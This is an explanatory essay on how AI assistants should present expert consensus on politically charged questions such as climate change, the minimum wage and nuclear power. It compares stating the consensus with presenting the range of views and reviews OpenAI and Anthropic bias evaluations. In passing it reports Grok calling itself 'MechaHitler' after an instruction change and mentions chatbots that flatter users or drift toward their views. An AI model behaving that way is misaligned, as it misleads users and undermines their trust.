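# How AI assistants should convey expert consensus on politically charged empirical questions

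## Expert consensus and three kinds of question

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions in ordinary conversation. People use them for recipes and spreadsheets, but also ask them factual questions on which political camps disagree, such as whether humans are warming the planet or whether genetically modified food is safe to eat. Researchers have studied many of these questions for decades, and nearly all of them agree on the answers to some but still disagree about others. Companies that build assistants now have to work out how the assistants should convey what researchers think in both cases.

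### Why the problem arises for assistants

Newspapers, textbooks and encyclopaedias have long faced a version of this problem. One change is that more people now put their questions to a single system. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a figure of 1.2 billion users, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported as weekly ChatGPT users in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of the 5,119 US adults surveyed use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 42% use them to search for information. Six in ten read the AI-written summaries that search engines place above results, so many people who have never opened a chatbot still get answers from one of these systems.

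Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 4.3 million publicly available conversations with AI assistants and found political content in 3.9% of them, using a broad definition that covers benefit forms and court rulings as well as elections. The rate ranged from 3.3% in one collection to 18.7% in another, where people had chosen to share their chats. Because the conversations are not a sample of all users, the overall figure doesn't show how often the general public asks about politics. About 65% of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, while only 9% offered an opinion or an argument.

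People are more likely to turn to an assistant first for some subjects than for others. Jung's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* describes AI systems as becoming the first stop for questions about health and science, and notes that users want a conclusion, whereas a search engine would have given them pages to read. The habit is much weaker for news. In the international survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents used a chatbot for news each week and just 1% called AI their main source. Of those who used chatbots for news, 24% said one reason was that a chatbot is the first place they go for most things.

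Polls also show that a minority of people, though not a negligible one, use chatbots for political information. Around the 2024 British general election, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, surveyed 2,499 adults and found that the equivalent of 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for this purpose. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports an American poll in which 56% of adults never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, but about 24% used them to fact-check something they had seen online or heard from someone. Expert consensus matters most directly in fact-checking, because the user has a disputed claim and wants to know whether it is true.

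Assistants also differ from newspapers in kind. A newspaper prints one article, which all its readers, including hostile ones, can see and complain about. An assistant writes a separate answer for each user, usually in private. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) points out that the assistant can also tailor its answer to what the user has already disclosed. Two neighbours who ask the same question about the climate may therefore get different answers and never find out.

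OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should reply in a "Model Spec", and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes a "constitution". Developers also add instructions and filters that outsiders mostly cannot see. Timoneda observes that writing such rules means deciding which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Those decisions affect how assistants answer. When Timoneda put the same questions to six assistants while varying the user's apparent politics, five kept the same position on climate change for every user. On abortion, some agreed with the user and others declined to take a side.

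### Settled, contested and value-mixed questions

An empirical question is one that observation could answer, at least in principle, such as how many people died in last summer's heatwave. A value question asks what is good, fair or worth having, and measurement alone cannot answer it. Whether a city should spend its money on cooling centres or schools is a value question, even though anyone deciding it would want to know the death toll.

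A question can divide the political parties and still be empirical, though people often assume that such questions are about values. An assistant that made this assumption would treat any fact as an opinion once enough politicians disputed it. Empirical questions differ greatly in how well the evidence settles them, which is separate from how much people argue about them.

A settled question is an empirical question on which the evidence leaves informed people little room to disagree. The example throughout is whether humans are the main cause of the warming since 1950. Several lines of evidence indicate that they are. Carbon dioxide traps heat, its concentration has risen, and the chemical signature of the added carbon points to fossil fuels. The sun's output has shown no matching increase. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, which is what we would expect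 from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. A settled question can still have dissenters, including some with doctorates, but they don't have an account that fits all the evidence about as well.

On a contested question, competent experts who know the evidence still disagree. One example is whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. In the textbook model of a competitive labour market, employers hire fewer workers when wages go up. But where a few employers dominate local hiring, they can hold pay below what workers are worth to them, and a moderate minimum wage may then eliminate no jobs, or even add some. In 1994 the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had recently raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, which had not. They found no sign that the increase had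 reduced employment. David Neumark and William Wascher re-examined the same episode with payroll records and found that it had. Economists have since made many more comparisons with better data, but they still disagree about which places make a fair comparison group.

Even a contested question usually has a part that experts agree on, and an assistant can state that part without taking a side on the rest. For example, hardly any economist doubts that a high enough minimum wage would reduce employment, though economists disagree about increases of the size that legislatures actually pass.

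A value-mixed question sounds factual, but answering it also requires judging what matters or how much risk is acceptable. One example is whether nuclear power is safe enough to expand. Part of this question is empirical. Nuclear plants have caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal plants, even counting the accident at Chernobyl. But deciding what is safe "enough" also requires a value judgment, which more reactor data would not settle. Someone may accept every figure about accidents and still think it wrong to leave waste for people thousands of years from now to look after, or may dread one rare disaster more than steady air pollution that kills more people. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people of different politics rate AI answers, argues that a question has no single objective answer if any part of it depends on genuinely contested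 values. It also warns against concluding that an assistant should avoid changing anyone's mind, since a system built on that rule would have to withhold the facts most likely to change minds.

The wording of a question can change which kind it is. "Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs?" is contested, but "Should the minimum wage go up?" is value-mixed, because a person who expects some job losses may still think higher pay for everyone else is worth it. "Has nuclear power killed fewer people than coal for the same electricity?" is close to settled. On climate, the size of future warming is less certain than the cause of past warming. Experts estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by roughly 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius, which is a wide range for people who live near the coast. Users do not word their questions with these distinctions in mind, and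 the hard cases need criteria, which come later.

### What expert consensus is, and what it is not

Expert consensus is agreement on a claim by the large majority of people with relevant expertise, ideally reached by partly independent routes. If a thousand researchers all rely on one flawed dataset, their agreement is little more reliable than the dataset. Agreement is much stronger evidence when people who study ice cores, ocean temperatures and satellite readings reach the same conclusion independently. The expertise must also be relevant, so a physicist's view of the minimum wage counts only as an educated layperson's.

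Expert consensus is distinct from public opinion, and the two can differ widely. In a 2022 survey, Americans split almost evenly on nuclear power, with 51% in favour and 47% against, whereas about 65% of American scientists in a 2015 survey favoured building more plants. But 65% is perhaps not a large majority, many of the scientists worked in fields remote from reactors or radiation, and the question was about policy, so their answers mixed judgments of fact with judgments of value. An assistant would therefore be wrong to report the result as "the experts say nuclear power is safe".

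Expert consensus also differs from an official position. Government agencies and professional bodies often state the consensus accurately. But an agency answers to ministers, and its advice can change after an election even if the research hasn't. A professional body may take a stand that its members never voted on. The distinction is somewhat urgent in the United States, where trust in information from the federal government has fallen since 2024 on subjects from the economy to health care, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). If an assistant treats "the agency's position" and "what researchers have found" as interchangeable, a user who has stopped believing the agency may well discount the research too.

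Expert consensus on an empirical question is evidence, sometimes very strong evidence, but it is not proof or the final word, and it has been wrong. For roughly half a century, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's proposal that the continents move, until measurements of the sea floor in the 1960s changed their minds. This case gives little support to habitual contrarians, because better evidence overturned the old view, and geologists then formed a new consensus around it fairly quickly.

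Perceived consensus is a member of the public's estimate of the share of experts who agree on a claim, which may differ from the actual share. For example, someone who guesses that half of climate scientists blame humans for recent warming has a perceived consensus of 50%.

False balance can push that guess away from the truth by presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported rival as if they had similar support. The standard example is a television debate between one climate scientist and one person who denies that humans are warming the planet. Even if both guests get equal time and courteous treatment, the viewer leaves with a wrong idea of where the evidence lies. The opposite error, inventing a consensus, gets less attention but is just as easy to make. An assistant would make it by telling users that economists had settled the minimum-wage question, in either direction.

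### How a factual question becomes politically charged

The physics of carbon dioxide is politically neutral. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, then the Republican presidential candidate, promised to act on the greenhouse effect, and the following year Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, gave a speech on climate change to the United Nations. The subject became politically charged later, as the obvious remedies involved taxes, regulation and international treaties, which conservatives had their own reasons to dislike. Industry-backed groups worked to make the science look doubtful, and party leaders took up positions their supporters could follow. Over time, especially in the United States, people's answers to questions about the atmosphere came to signal their political side.

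Once an answer signals which group a person belongs to, giving the wrong one can hurt their standing in that group. Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979, predicts that members of a group will try to think alike and to differ from rival groups. The legal scholar Dan Kahan adds that one person's beliefs about the climate have practically no effect on the climate, but may have a large effect on how that person gets on with friends, family and colleagues. It can therefore be sensible for an individual to believe what the group believes, even if the result is bad for everyone when millions of people do it. If Kahan is right, supplying the missing fact may not be enough, because ignorance is only part of the problem.

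The same thing happens on the left with genetically modified food. Scientists who have reviewed the evidence broadly agree that the crops now on the market are no riskier to eat than their conventional counterparts, and the US National Academies of Sciences reached that conclusion in 2016. Green parties in Europe and environmental groups such as Greenpeace have nonetheless campaigned against these crops for decades. In those circles, people who doubt the food's safety also tend to distrust large agricultural companies, oppose heavy pesticide use and prefer natural farming, and someone who calls the food safe can seem to be siding with the companies. The parallel with climate change is loose, because American voters divide by party far less sharply over modified food than over warming, and some objections, such as those about who owns the seeds, are not about food safety. But whether the food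 is safe to eat is an empirical question, and part of the left dislikes the experts' answer.

Users may therefore hear an assistant's plain factual reply as taking a side. People disagree about how it should answer. Some think it should state what experts have concluded, plainly and with no more hedging than the experts would use. Others think it should present the range of views that informed people hold and let the user decide. Still others think it should weigh the evidence itself and report its own conclusion, even when most experts disagree.

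## The view that assistants should state what experts have concluded

On this view, an assistant asked what causes global warming should say that humans are the main cause and that nearly all climate scientists agree, and it should leave out doubts that those scientists don't have. Climate scientists, science journalists and press critics have argued for something like this for decades. Most of them were thinking of newspapers and broadcasters, but the argument applies to chatbots with little change.

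### Why laypeople need to know what experts think

The philosopher John Hardwig began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these beliefs, but not for all of them. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) summarizes the reason: the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect are too limited. To check the cause of global warming personally, someone would have to learn how researchers correct old thermometer records and how the carbon in coal differs from the carbon in living plants. Specialists have much the same problem outside their own subject, so a researcher who drills ice cores takes the satellite measurements largely on trust.

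Laypeople therefore need some guide other than the evidence. Hardwig thought they had no choice but to trust experts blindly. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, answered that laypeople can consider an expert's track record, how well the expert deals with critics, and whether other experts agree. Most people can't easily look up a climatologist's track record, and a confident speaker can win a debate while being wrong. The level of agreement is easier to use because it can be stated in a sentence. It can mislead, for instance when all the experts have relied on the same faulty data, but the argument only requires it to be better than a layperson's other guides, such as one congenial expert or the opinion of friends.

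People often underestimate how much experts agree. In a 2016 Pew survey, only 14% of Americans thought almost all scientists considered genetically modified food safe to eat.

If these premises hold, an assistant can't stay neutral by keeping quiet about the consensus. The user probably already underestimates how much experts agree, and an answer that sets out "arguments on both sides" leaves that estimate unchanged or lowers it. Such an answer can leave the user misinformed even if every sentence in it is true. Users don't underestimate agreement on every subject, though. On the minimum wage, people who have heard only one side may well think economists agree more than they do, and by the same argument, an assistant must then tell them about the disagreement.

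### False balance in newspapers and at the BBC

Much of the case against diluting a consensus comes from studies of the press. A reporter without the time or training to check a scientific claim can quote one person on each side and let readers decide. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) measured how often American newspapers did this with global warming. They found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002 in four leading papers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and sampled roughly every sixth one.

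Of the 340 sampled stories that dealt with whether humans contribute to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes. Another 35% mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution, and Boykoff and Boykoff judged this kind of story closest to what scientists thought. About 6% emphasised doubts, and about 6% gave only the human explanation. So the coverage they preferred still mentioned the sceptics, but didn't give them equal weight.

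The balanced stories became common in 1990, after two years in which most coverage had stressed the human contribution to climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff attributed the change to the growing politicisation of the subject and to a small group of sceptics who began appearing regularly in the news. Some of the sceptics' backers saw the value of balanced coverage. A draft plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups, leaked in 1998, proposed recruiting and training sympathetic scientists. One of its measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

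The study has weaknesses that matter for assistants. Boykoff and Boykoff held the whole period to one standard, although the consensus was still forming. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, thought the warming so far might be largely natural, and it did not report a "discernible" human influence until 1995. Some of the balance in the early 1990s was therefore fair. The study also counted articles and did not measure what readers believed. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), a post on a science journalist's blog, objected that surveys had repeatedly shown that the American public accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. That weakens the claim that balance had misled readers about the climate, but someone can accept that the planet is warming and still believe that scientists are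 divided.

A later post, Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), made a more damaging point. Boykoff and Boykoff had also found that 78% of stories about what to do about warming balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too because, they argued, scientists agreed that immediate, mandatory action was needed. Inkstain replied that what the science shows and what governments ought to do are separate questions. An assistant that fully adopted the study's approach would present a policy as an expert finding. The view is easier to defend if it covers only the facts about warming and its likely effects.

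The BBC argued over the same problem for years. In 2011 Steve Jones, a geneticist at University College London, reviewed its science coverage for the BBC Trust, then its governing body. He warned of being "trapped into false balance", as quoted in an LSE blog post. Jones recommended "due weight", which Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of ‘due weight’ in the BBC’s coverage* (2012) explains as conveying where the weight of scientific opinion lies while leaving room for scientific disagreement. As an example of progress, the Trust cited an editor's suggestion that an item on primate research include two scientific perspectives instead of the usual supporter and opponent.

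Carbon Brief found that climate coverage often still presented the science as a debate between two sides. In June 2012 one programme had a newspaper blogger and an environmental campaigner debate whether warming had stopped. That September another programme followed a sound report on Arctic sea ice with a discussion between a Conservative MP and the leader of the Green Party. Producers had apparently booked the two to talk about policy, but they ended up arguing about the science.

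BBC managers resisted part of Jones's advice. David Jordan, the head of editorial policy, told a parliamentary committee that Jones wanted dissenters kept off the air. Jones called this a misrepresentation. When the committee criticised the BBC in 2014, the BBC replied that it did not believe in "erasing wider viewpoints", according to Climate Home News' *Damning report from MPs says BBC should adopt clear editorial guidelines*. That year, its *Today* programme set Brian Hoskins, a professor of meteorology, against Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a group campaigning against climate policy. CCCEP's *BBC impartiality between scientific facts and ‘sceptic’ fictions*, a commentary from a British climate research centre, called the pairing "a complete mismatch".

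*Today* interviewed Lawson again in 2017, and this time the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, ruled that the programme had broken the rules by not challenging his false claims enough. A few months later, BBC journalists received instructions on covering climate change, which Hickman (2018) published in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. Under the guidance, they did not need a "denier" to balance a report, just as they would not look for someone to deny a football score. Sceptics could still take part in debates about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do, and even an outright denier might occasionally appear if the interviewer knew the subject. The argument about priorities has continued, and the guidelines that took effect in September 2025 put impartiality ahead of accuracy, as Broadcast reported in *Corporation places much-debated topic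 ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*, though an editor can't tell from the order alone how to handle a sceptic.

An assistant can produce false balance more easily than a broadcaster can. According to Jones, when the *Today* producers wanted someone to oppose a new IPCC report, they tried more than a dozen qualified climate scientists, found nobody, and settled for a retired geologist. The difficulty of finding a guest was at least a hint about where expert opinion lay. A language model can write a fluent sceptical argument whether or not any qualified scientist would make it.

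### Wikipedia's rule on due weight

Under Wikipedia's written rule on due weight, an article should cover the significant views that reliable sources have published, each in proportion to its prominence in those sources. What the public or the editors believe doesn't count. Editors state undisputed facts without adding "according to scientists". They can usually leave out the view of a tiny minority, though an article about that view may describe it at length if readers also learn what most scholars think. Jimmy Wales, a Wikipedia co-founder, suggested a rough test in 2003, which was that an editor should easily find standard reference works that support a majority view and easily name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. Where good sources of about equal standing conflict, editors describe both positions.

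Wikipedia's approach suits an assistant better than the BBC's guidance does, because it covers contested questions as well as settled ones and deals with how to write a text, whereas a broadcaster mostly has to choose guests. But anyone can see a Wikipedia article's sources and dispute its weighting on a public page, while an assistant's user cannot see how the model decided how much weight to give each view.

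### Language models as "consensus machines"

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather thinks assistants already state expert conclusions much of the time without a rule, and he explained why in *Consensus machines*, published in The Climate Brink in November 2025. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, so it becomes likely to give answers that appear there often and consistently. Developers then train it on the answers people prefer, which tends to reduce many plausible replies to one. Many assistants also look up documents as they answer, which shifts their replies towards whatever those documents support. The result is usually the mainstream position, and users have to make an effort to get a model to cast doubt on climate change. Hausfather found that even Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, mostly gave accurate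 answers about climate, vaccines, evolution and genetically modified food, although its developers had tried to shift its politics.

Hausfather hopes that assistants will give the public more facts in common. Someone who distrusts vaccines can scroll through search results to find a site that agrees with them, but an assistant gives one answer. If it draws on scientific journals and IPCC reports, expert findings reach people who would never have read either, somewhat as the evening news once gave Americans of both parties much of the same information. Hausfather is only "cautiously hopeful" and expects the leading models to stay in the mainstream while weaker, slanted ones attract users who want them. Developers can also interfere. In 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated, and it soon began calling itself "MechaHitler". Hausfather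 sees this as a warning that developers can easily tilt a model, but also as a sign that crude attempts may ruin the product.

The weak point of this view is the assumption that claims common in a model's training text reflect expert opinion. Hausfather concedes that a model's "consensus" is not a vote of experts. Climate Etc.'s *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change* (2026), from a blog critical of mainstream climate science, complains that models repeat the phrase "99% consensus" because it saturates their training text, without having investigated the claim. An essay from MIT raises the opposite worry, that models may not recognise biased text that denies climate change. It gives the example of ExxonMobil, which spent decades paying for editorial-style advertisements of this kind in newspapers such as the *New York Times*. Both are right that frequency is a poor test of truth.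 On climate change, the mainstream answer matches the experts' answer, but where popular writing departs from the research, a model could repeat the popular error just as fluently. Developers who hold this view would therefore have to check a model's answers against what experts think.

### Objections and replies

An assistant that follows the experts will repeat their mistakes, and may make those mistakes harder to correct. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger gives the origin of Covid-19 as an example. He says that for the first few years of the pandemic, Wikipedia editors either excluded the theory that the virus had escaped from a laboratory or labelled it a conspiracy theory. In June 2025 an article on the subject still said that no evidence supported the theory, although many scientists by then took it seriously. Sanger blames the rule that articles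 should follow reliable sources, because the editors who decide which sources are reliable largely decide which side an article favours.

Supporters of the view can answer that the editors misjudged expert opinion and that following it properly would have helped. In early 2020 hardly anyone had the relevant evidence, so there was no consensus to report. In a 2024 survey, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other researchers gave, on average, a 77% chance to a natural origin and 21% to a research accident. An assistant reporting those figures would have presented the laboratory theory as less likely but far from absurd. Experts also change their minds, as geologists did about moving continents, and an assistant can change its answer when they do. But this defence depends on telling a real consensus from a hasty one at the time, which many careful people failed to do in 2020.

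Holders of this view argue that it is useful even when experts are split, because experts can say what both sides accept, which evidence they interpret differently and roughly how opinion divides, and an assistant can report this. That is a good answer for the minimum wage, but on such questions it leaves little difference between this view and the view that an assistant should present the range of opinion.

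Questions that mix facts and values are harder. Hardwig's list of beliefs he holds on trust includes the belief that nuclear power plants are "not safe (enough)", but engineers could have settled only part of that question for him. Under the careful form of the view, the assistant reports what engineers have found and tells the user plainly that the rest is a matter of values.

Someone who thinks climate scientists are corrupt has no obvious reason to be moved by how many of them agree. Proponents of stating the consensus respond by pointing to experiments. *The consensus on consensus messaging* (Cook, 2019) counts most of these as favourable, though a few found no effect or some resistance. Proponents can add that an assistant can also explain evidence, such as the cooling of the upper atmosphere, that a suspicious user can follow without deferring to the experts. Other ways of answering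 also require trust, since a user who doesn't believe thousands of scientists would have to believe a company's software instead. Some users will still reject the answer or move to an assistant that flatters them. Proponents accept that loss because the alternative is to give people less accurate answers the less they trust the experts.

### Answers to the three example questions

If a user asked whether humans are the main cause of the warming since 1950, an assistant that follows this view would answer yes, mention that nearly all climate scientists agree, and briefly summarize the evidence. It would bring up dissenters only if asked, and would describe them as a small minority whose explanations fit the evidence poorly.

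If asked whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, an assistant following this view would say that economists disagree about moderate increases, with some studies finding job losses and others finding few or none. It would add that nearly all economists expect losses if the minimum goes high enough.

If asked whether nuclear power is safe enough to expand, an assistant following this view would report that nuclear plants have killed far fewer people than coal plants per unit of electricity. It would add that "safe enough" depends on how much weight the user gives to rare accidents and long-lived waste, and that engineers have no special authority on that judgment.

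## The view that assistants should present the range of views

Most people would be content for an assistant to lay out the considerations on a question such as nuclear safety and stop. Some people think it should do the same for political questions generally, by presenting the best arguments for each position that informed people hold and letting the user decide.

### Why leave the conclusion to the user

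If a popular assistant leans slightly towards one party, it does so in millions of private conversations at once, and it has few rivals to offset it, whereas a partisan newspaper columnist has rivals in other papers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* cites experiments in which talking to a language model changed people's political attitudes, in one case without anyone intending to persuade them. A company whose assistant argued for political conclusions could therefore influence elections without meaning to, and voters would have no way to hold it to account. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) argues that a model fails to help individual users form their own judgments if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments.

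An assistant is also of little use to people who have stopped trusting it. If conservatives decided that ChatGPT was a liberal product and moved to a chatbot built to agree with them, they would no longer see ChatGPT's answers on anything, including questions where the evidence is clear. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* borrows an idea from the study of mediation, where a mediator stays neutral to keep the trust of both parties. The paper favors one source of information that everyone trusts over several that are each trusted by a different hostile group. It doesn't object to AI built for advocacy, as long as a number of widely used models remain acceptable to all sides.

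Developers can also be wrong about which questions are settled. The Wikipedia editors who treated the laboratory theory of Covid-19 as a conspiracy theory presumably thought they were being accurate. An assistant that had presented the evidence for both theories would have had less to correct. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", partly because someone who has never done so doesn't really understand their own. Anthropic's "Ideological Turing Test" is a practical version of this idea. A model passes if it can describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support.

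The "range of views" can mean the range among experts or the range among the public, and people who hold this view don't always make clear which they mean. Climate scientists differ very little on what caused recent warming, so an assistant that reports the range of their views will sound much like one that states the consensus. Voters disagree widely on the same question, and an assistant that reports the range of views among them will produce false balance.

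### OpenAI's policy of objectivity by default

OpenAI published the newest edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents the rules as following from a few underlying values, including minimizing harm and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed rules on style but kept the default that the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. A user who has mentioned volunteering for the Republicans should therefore get the same answer about the climate as anyone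 else. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connects this rule with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users.

The policy predates this edition. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described a principle called "Seek the truth together". It compares the model to a high-integrity human assistant who helps people make their own best decisions and avoids steering them with an agenda.

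To be objective under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should be accurate and should not dilute a factual statement to accommodate a view that the evidence has refuted. When there are several significant views, it should describe each fairly and give each attention in proportion to its support. On moral questions, and on policy questions that depend on value judgments, it should generally provide context without taking a stance. But on some moral questions, such as whether slavery is acceptable, it should say plainly that the practice is wrong.

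According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should respond to false or unsupported premises. Someone who asks why scientists have stopped believing in global warming is assuming something false, and an assistant that merely listed reasons would be confirming it.

On settled questions, OpenAI's policy is close to the view that assistants should state what experts have concluded. It differs mainly in how much it leaves open on other questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the October edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance on difficult cases. Assistants need guidance less on the shape of the Earth than on whether a dissenting minority, of economists for instance, holds a significant view or a refuted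 one. A rule that gives views attention according to their support also doesn't specify whose support counts.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure equal treatment

In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of whether its models kept to the policy. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic's question, running from liberal and emotionally charged through neutral to conservative and emotionally charged. On immigration, the neutral version asked about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one began by declaring that the country was being invaded. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

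- User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes. Disagreeing about facts doesn't count.
- User escalation: taking up the user's political slant and amplifying it.
- Personal political expression: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: stressing one perspective or leaving others out where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user has not asked for one side only.
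- Political refusals: declining to discuss a political question without a valid reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than one answer in 10,000 showed any sign of political bias. Most of those conversations had nothing to do with politics, so the estimate is less impressive than it sounds.

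The definition of asymmetric coverage includes the word "legitimate", so the grader, which is OpenAI's own model, has to classify viewpoints as legitimate or not before it can identify an omission. If it classifies the idea that the sun caused recent warming as legitimate, a correct answer about the climate looks biased. The test measures whether a model treats views as OpenAI would wish.

Anthropic took a different approach a month later. Its paired-prompt method compares a model's replies to two requests on the same subject from opposite political sides, such as a request to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and a request to argue for the Republican alternative. The evaluation used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Some were requests for persuasive essays, and others were for stories, jokes or an assessment of the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on whether the model had helped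 both sides equally well, whether it had acknowledged opposing views and whether it had refused.

The main score measured even-handedness, which means treating requests from opposing political sides with equal depth, quality and willingness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regarded the top four as about equal. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers, and Llama 4 did so in 31%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

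Claude was the grader, so it may have favoured Claude's replies. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a subsample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This agreement doesn't rule out a bias that both models share, but it makes simple favouritism less likely. The test also covered mainly American politics and looked only at single replies to short requests, so it could not detect a model that starts out fair but drifts towards the user's views as the conversation goes on.

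None of the grades measures accuracy. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that human activity caused recent warming, and another asks for one arguing that the sun did. Two essays of equal length and polish would score well, even though one is wrong. The grader also checks whether the evidence in both replies is similarly strong, so a model could lose marks for giving weaker evidence in the solar essay, even though no stronger evidence exists. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every subject and to offer several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, but a high score for even-handedness does not prove that a model does either.

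### Neutrality as the greatest equal approval

Both companies decided for themselves what a fair answer looks like, whereas *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* leaves that to the people on each side of an issue. It defines the neutral answer as the one with "maximum equal approval". Finding that answer means first discarding any answer if there is another that one side likes better and the other side likes at least as well. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

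Suppose supporters and opponents of a carbon tax rate four answers out of 100. Supporters give the first answer 80 and opponents give it 40. The second gets 68 from supporters and 66 from opponents, the third gets 60 from both, and the fourth gets 45 and 78. The third answer's ratings are equal, but it drops out because both sides prefer the second. The gaps for the remaining answers are 40, 2 and 33 points, so the second answer is the neutral one because it has the smallest gap. Without first removing answers that both sides like less than another, the rule could select one that everyone disliked equally.

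To test this, the researchers chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control, a carbon tax and a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour. They took 200 questions from posts on Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the ordinary replies of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote the other three, one from each side's perspective and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 participants each stated a position on four issues and rated one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings.

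The table gives average approval across the 20 issues. A score of 0 means everyone strongly disagreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", 0.5 is neutral, and 1 means everyone strongly agreed.

| Answer | People on the more conservative side | People on the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, ordinary reply | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary reply | 0.62 | 0.69 |
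| GPT, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, ordinary reply | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The balanced answer was the neutral one on 12 of the 20 issues, far more often than any other. People preferred to read their own side's case, but switching to the balanced answer lowered their approval by less than 10% on average. When they rated fairness instead, their ratings fell by 2% or less. Grok's replies were almost as even as the balanced ones but, like the third answer in the carbon-tax example, they usually lost to an answer that both sides liked better. Liberals approved of the other four models' ordinary replies more than conservatives did, though on some issues, such as school vouchers, conservatives gave most of the models higher approval.

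This is good evidence for the claim about trust. It suggests that a company wouldn't have to flatter each camp to keep its trust, and people who approved of an answer were also more likely to say they would trust and use the model. But the average of 0.68 is below the 0.75 that represents plain agreement, and saying in a survey that one would use a model is easier than giving up one that agrees with everything. Balanced answers also did much worse on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they got the balanced answer instead of their own side's. The researchers attributed such drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant replied to the balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

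### The US executive order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires a form of neutrality in the language models federal agencies buy. Its examples of what had gone wrong include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

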